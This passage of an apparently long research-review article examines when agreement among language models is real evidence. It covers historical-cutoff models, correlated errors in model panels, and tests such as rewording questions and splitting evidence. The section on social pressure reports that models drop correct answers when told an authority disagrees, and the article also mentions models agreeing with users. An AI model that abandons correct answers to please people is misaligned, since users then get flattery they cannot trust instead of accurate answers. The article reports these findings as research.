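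The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they considered a result. These scores measure accuracy rather than agreement, but they suggest that the stated confidence of a panel of models would be a poor guide to which of its predictions to trust.

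*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) shows that a much longer gap is possible. Its model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. Ordinary assistant training would have taught the model modern ideas, so Luo and colleagues built its example answers from words in passages of the period, plus a short list of function words such as "the". TypewriterLM predicted descriptions of events after its cutoff less well than descriptions of earlier events, while a modern model showed no such change.

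Some later text still got in because the library's records sometimes date a journal by the year it began. A volume from the 1960s could pass the filter if its journal started before 1913. Luo and colleagues traced the model's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such volumes.

The measured leakage was small. Under strict scoring, which required the right year and some correct detail, TypewriterLM got at most 0.1% of the later events right. It got only 6.2% of the earlier ones right, so its low score on later events partly reflects poor recall of events in general. Luo and colleagues add that their tests might miss subtler leaks, such as modern social values.

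A larger model recalls more but also leaks information from after its cutoff more obviously. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on text from before 1931. In Luo's test, it recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff. It also correctly gave Franklin Roosevelt as US president in 1936, along with some details of the Second World War.

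Modern ideas can also enter through assistant training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers during this stage, and talkie then trained on conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. After such training, an earlier version wrote in lists, like a modern chatbot. If several historical models learned from the same modern assistant, their agreement might come from its habits rather than from the old text.

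The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie rates a second world war as unlikely. If every model trained on text from that period gave the same answer, it would be a false consensus of the kind the test is meant to count. One model's answer cannot show how common such cases are.

There are now enough historical models for a small panel. *GPT-1905* has a cutoff just before Einstein published special relativity, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Researchers would need to check each one for leaks of later text. The standard version of the related GPT-1900 includes some later text, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a collection of Chinese texts from before 1424 in which 19% of the documents contained editorial material from the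 eighteenth century.

TypewriterLM and GPT-1905 learned from the same collection of digitized library books, so they probably share expectations, as modern models do. Those shared expectations are useful here, although they would be a drawback in most panels, because the aim is to learn how strong agreement is as evidence when models' training text overlaps. Adding the Polish models would help show whether different text leads to different answers.

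Nobody seems to have asked several of these models a set of once-open scientific questions and scored their agreement. Luo and colleagues mention retrospective forecasting only as a future use. The best-known proposal in this area is about discovery. Demis Hassabis has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could come up with general relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites a recent attempt called Machina Mirabilis. A test of agreement would be much easier for the models, which would only have to weigh theories people had already proposed.

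Today's historical models may be too weak even for that. TypewriterLM correctly answered 43% of a set of easy grade-school science questions. Guessing would score about 25%, and a modern model about half its size scored 77%. So even if a panel of such models often agreed on false hypotheses, stronger models might do better with the same evidence.

The number of suitable questions is also limited. If the models' consensus were right on 30 of 50 questions, the 95% interval around that 60% would run from about 46% to 74%. The test could include only disputes that later evidence settled. Consensus may be less reliable on questions that stay open, and the test could not detect that.

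## When agreement is informative and how to test for it

Agreement among models is often good evidence, and the best support for this comes from tests on math problems. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model, Qwen3-235B, write 12 solutions to each problem, then compared ways of choosing among them. Self-consistency picked the most common answer. In self-scoring, Qwen rated each of its own solutions. For cross-model agreement, three models from other developers solved the problem without seeing Qwen's work, and Liu chose the solution whose answer most of them had also reached.

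| Questions | Self-scoring | Self-consistency | Cross-model agreement | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30.0% | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 62.2% | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 93.2% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

On AIME 2024, cross-model agreement selected a correct answer whenever one was among the candidates. It beat self-consistency by six questions, but the test has only 30. On GPQA, its lead was not statistically significant.

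The other three models may be better at mathematics than Qwen, so Liu also compared groups with the same average accuracy. On AIME 2024, groups of different models beat repeated samples from one model by 12 to 17 points, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the advantage almost disappeared. These results are fair evidence that grouping models with different errors helps, as Aitchison and colleagues found for forecasting teams, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

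### Why scattered wrong answers help

Liu explains these results with a formula that uses three measurements: the models' average accuracy, their error correlation, and the share of their errors that fall on one common wrong answer, written s. It assumes that every question has its own difficulty, which is the same for all models. The probability that M models all give the same wrong answer is then

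P(same wrong answer) = s^M × P(all M are wrong)

Suppose four models are each right 60% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.5. Under Liu's assumptions they are all right on 37% of questions and all wrong on 19%. How far to trust a unanimous answer then depends on s:

| Share of errors on the common wrong answer | All four agree on it | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% of questions | 99.6% |
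| 50% | 1.2% | 97% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 100% | 19% | 66% |

The models are equally accurate and equally correlated in every row. In the top row, their agreement is nearly conclusive because models that get a question wrong usually give different wrong answers. The bottom row applies to any yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer. There, an answer that four models agree on is only slightly more likely to be right than a single model's answer, which is right 60% of the time.

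Liu's measurements fit this pattern. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. The GPQA figure is probably too low. It comes from 26 unanimous answers, six of which Liu's program marked wrong. Two of the six were correct but in an unexpected format, and a third gave the right quantity in a different unit. Counting just the first two as correct would raise the figure to 85%. The other three seem to be real shared mistakes. In one, all four models linked a spectral line to its most familiar astronomical source.

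The formula's estimates of the panel's accuracy were off by about three percentage points on average, and by more on the hardest mathematics. Liu estimates that a few hundred marked questions are enough for all three measurements, but they require an answer key, so nobody can make them on an underdetermined question. If such a question has only two serious answers, the bottom row is the relevant one.

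### When agreement tracks correctness

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited the same habit and reached a more cautious conclusion. Ding used results from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who put GPQA and AIME questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each, and checked whether the majority answer was more often right when more of the 50 samples agreed.

It was, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and two conditions made a difference:

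- **Many possible answers.** The correlation was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, which has four options.
- **Agreement that varies.** The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Agreement that is nearly always high can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason in writing, 28% of such answers were wrong.

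The study tested 2025 models and mostly measured how much a model agrees with itself, whereas Liu measured agreement between models, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found agreement more reliable when answers were open-ended than when models chose from a short list.

Ding also compared models from different developers on a small set of 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with about 38% expected from each model's general preferences among the answer letters. Agreement between models from different companies therefore doesn't prove that an answer is correct, though some of these questions may have faulty answer keys.

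### How many votes a panel is worth

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two styles of prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so by the standard formula the ten judges provided as much information as about 3.5 independent ones.

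Counting each judge's vote as a separate observation can change a study's conclusions. If ten judges compare two systems on 100 questions, an analyst who counts 1,000 votes will be more confident than one who counts 100 questions. In one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79% of simulated comparisons when they counted votes and in 52% when they counted questions. In 28% of comparisons, the difference was significant only when they counted votes. That share was the highest of the four categories, and in mathematics it was at most 2%.

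A difference can still be real after it loses statistical significance. One side of each comparison consisted of the responses that the reference labels marked as better, so the first method may often have given the right result, but with more certainty than the votes could support.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Yet their majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten weaker judges on the same questions. The effective number of judges describes how much extra judges add, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using it to predict a panel's accuracy.

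Wrong labels could explain much of the 0.56 correlation. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that each judge makes independent mistakes on another 4% of questions. Each judge would then appear to be about 92% accurate, as these three did, and their errors would correlate at about 0.46 without any shared flaw. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had little effect on the ten weaker judges' correlation, but a few wrong labels make up a much larger share of a strong judge's apparent errors.

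### Compare the consensus with settled questions

According to *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), if the models all have the same internal representation of a question, their answers alone can't reveal whether their consensus is right. The same is true when every developer's models share a bias. In both cases, someone has to supply judgments from outside the panel.

An underdetermined question has no known answer to check the models against, so the closest substitute is a set of similar questions that have since been answered. An investigator can compare how often the models agree with each other and how often they match the correct answers, as Dooskin did with web pages, and calculate the consensus ratio from the results.

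Shared mistakes are the most useful part of the record. *Data Fusion* (2015), which deals with conflicting databases, uses the number of false values two sources share to judge whether one copied the other. A tempting mistake can also lead two language models to give the same false answer even when neither copied the other.

The test depends on how closely the settled questions resemble the open ones. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled a small model eight times on each medical question. Of the unanimous answers, 13.4% were wrong on a standard exam and 79% on an expert-level one. Someone who checked the model only on the standard exam would have badly overestimated how far to trust its unanimous answers on the harder questions. Models may also have memorized the answers to settled questions, which would make their consensus look more reliable than it is on open ones.

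### Reverse or reword the question

If a consensus depends on how a question is worded, rewording the question may break it. *FramingQA* (2026) compares questions that name the right answer with questions that name a wrong one, and reports that models answer inconsistently about the same fact. An investigator can therefore ask about both a claim and its opposite. If a model gives them probabilities of 70% and 55%, which add up to 125%, at least one of those figures reflects the wording.

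Reversing the question needs care because a negative question can itself prompt a yes answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) avoids this by asking "Is it true that" in one version and "Is it false that" in the other.

Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a small model to forecast. Afterward, the model's inconsistency between paraphrases was 17% to 33% lower, depending on the measure, but its inconsistency between a question and its negation was 37% to 46% higher.

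With multiple-choice questions, the investigator should also reorder the options. When Ding did this on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it gave the same answer in every order on only 35% of them. The sample is small, but models this sensitive to order could agree on an option because of its position rather than its content.

Another version of the test applies social pressure. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) took models that had answered correctly and told them either that the user had doubts or that an authority disagreed. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, dropped its correct answer 36.5 percentage points more often when told of an authority's disagreement than when told of the user's doubts. The authority's disagreement was invented and came with no argument, though an expert's disagreement is arguably some evidence.

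Consensus among models is suspect if it disappears when the question is reworded. If it persists, that rules out the wording as the explanation, but the answer may still come from a prior, as the guesses in Zou and Liu's regression study did.

### Give the models different evidence

Models that read the same documents can all be misled by the same one. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) divided up the evidence to avoid this. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast 375 prediction-market questions, each with up to 30 documents. All three copies saw the most relevant half, and each saw a different part of the rest. The copies then read one another's explanations and forecast again. The final Brier score was 0.178, 12% to 18% better than the strongest methods in the comparison.

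Li and colleagues calculate that the error correlation falls from 1 to 0.5 when the copies share half the evidence instead of all of it. The calculation assumes that every error comes from the documents and that the shared and private parts contribute equally. A shared prior would add an error common to all three copies, however the documents are divided. If it contributed as much error as the documents do, the correlation would be 0.75.

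An investigator can test whether agreement is informative by giving each model a different part of the evidence and checking whether they still agree. The same models should also answer with no evidence. If they give the same verdict without evidence, the documents were probably not the reason for it. This comparison matters most on questions the evidence does not settle, where each part may be so weak that the models fall back on what they already expected. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting how much the models' evidence overlaps as well as how different the models are.

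The investigator can also look for evidence against the consensus. Wang and colleagues did this with unanimous medical answers, then had the model answer again. On three exams, the model changed 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and 3% to 6% of its right ones, so a change is a useful warning. But most wrong answers also stayed the same, and right answers were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as likely to do so. These results come from one small model, although two others showed a similar difference.

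### Hide telling names

Names can trigger an expectation before a model has considered the data. In Zou and Liu's study, the models' guesses fell to zero or near zero when the feature names were removed. In a scientific dispute, an investigator could label two theories A and B, describe them, list the observations, and ask which theory fits better. If the models agree only when the theories are named, their agreement probably depends on the theories' reputations.

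But names also carry legitimate knowledge. A doctor who knows only that "drug A" lowered "marker B" has lost information that should affect the diagnosis. A change in the answer therefore shows that the name mattered, but doesn't show that its influence was a mistake. The test can also miss a name's influence if a model recognizes a famous dispute from its details.

### Compare the reasons as well as the verdicts

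Models that all give the same reason have made only one argument, so it is tempting to count three different reasons as three arguments.

*Do Four LLMs Think Independently?*, a small exercise, shows the difficulty. It is a draft post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written by language models, so it serves only as an illustration. The draft reports asking Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Grok for verdicts on six claims, along with three specific pieces of supporting evidence. The four models' verdicts matched on every claim, but the words in their supporting evidence overlapped by only 7% to 19% on average, depending on the claim. Substituting this overlap for the error correlation in the effective-number formula gives an average of 2.83 independent models, and the draft concludes that the models reach the same verdicts by different paths.

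That doesn't follow. For the claim that water boils at 100°C at normal pressure, this measure counts the four models as 2.55 independent witnesses, but they could have used different words for the same textbook fact. The exercise also didn't include a comparison with one model asked four times, which might produce equally varied wording. The verdict-level figure of 1.00 is just as uninformative, because four independent experts would also agree about boiling water.

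Different reasons for the same answer can even be a sign that the answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned the correct answer will keep citing the same mechanism, while one repeating a misconception will give a new justification each time. Their results support this only weakly. When a correct unanimous answer was compared with an incorrect one, the explanations for the correct answer supported each other better about 59% to 61% of the time, where chance is 50%.

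The reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of moral judgments, found that models could agree with people about equally often while giving quite different reasons, and it cautions that its measure covers only the reasons models express. A more direct check would be to tell each model that its main reason is false and ask again. If the verdict never changes, the stated reasons probably weren't supporting it, but a change may only reflect a tendency to agree with the user.

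### Trace whether sources count twice

A model may cite several papers that all report one study. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical trials in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. In one case, GPT-5.5 saw a report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, followed by either a later analysis of the same trial or a report of a separate one. When asked directly, it identified the separate trial all ten times. But when asked to weigh the evidence, it counted the later analysis as independent support all five times.

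The same thing happened in both of the other original cases. In two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four times in five to none. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but they show that a model can identify that two papers share a source and still count both.

Counting every source only once can go too far. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out what three matching reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time:

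| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Reports that share a source can still add information unless they are exact copies. When the reports' errors were independent, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once made their answers less accurate, because both followed the instruction perfectly. Tracing also works only for sources the models cite. Nobody can trace how often a study appeared in their training text, or how much that repetition shaped their priors.

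### From five matching votes to a probability

Suppose biologists disagree about why a seabird population has shrunk, and the data fit overfishing and warming seas about equally well. An investigator puts the probability that overfishing was the main cause at 50%, then asks five models from five developers whether it was. All five answers are yes.

1. **Count the votes.** Each model has been right 70% of the time on similar questions, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the votes were independent, five of them would give odds of 69 to 1, or 98.6%.
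2. **Allow for correlated errors.** With an error correlation of 0.7, the five models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Using that as the number of votes gives about 75%. This is a crude shortcut, which can miss a tendency to blame fishing that all five models share.
3. **Check settled disputes.** The investigator finds 60 older disputes about shrinking marine populations, half of which turned out to be due to fishing. The models unanimously blamed fishing in 24 of those 30, but also in 12 of the other 30. The consensus ratio is 2, which gives 67%.
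4. **Reverse the question.** When asked whether warming was the main cause, two of the five models say yes again, so only three blame fishing under both wordings. The investigator repeats the older disputes with both wordings and finds this exact pattern in 6 of the 30 fishing cases and 4 of the others. The ratio is now 1.5, which gives 60%.

The fourth step replaces the third, because multiplying the two ratios would count the same votes twice. The fourth step also relies on very small counts, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 4.8, which corresponds to a range of 32% to 83%.

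The investigator then finds that three of the four papers the models cited used the same bird counts. If the models also double-counted papers in the older disputes, their record already reflects that error, and the investigator has no reason to lower the 60% again. But if the investigator had read those bird counts before settling on 50%, that starting figure already included part of the models' evidence, and even 60% may be too high.

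Adding a sixth model would do little to narrow the range. It would help to include more disputes that have been settled, or to check something on which the two explanations differ, such as whether the birds recovered where fishing stopped but the sea kept warming.
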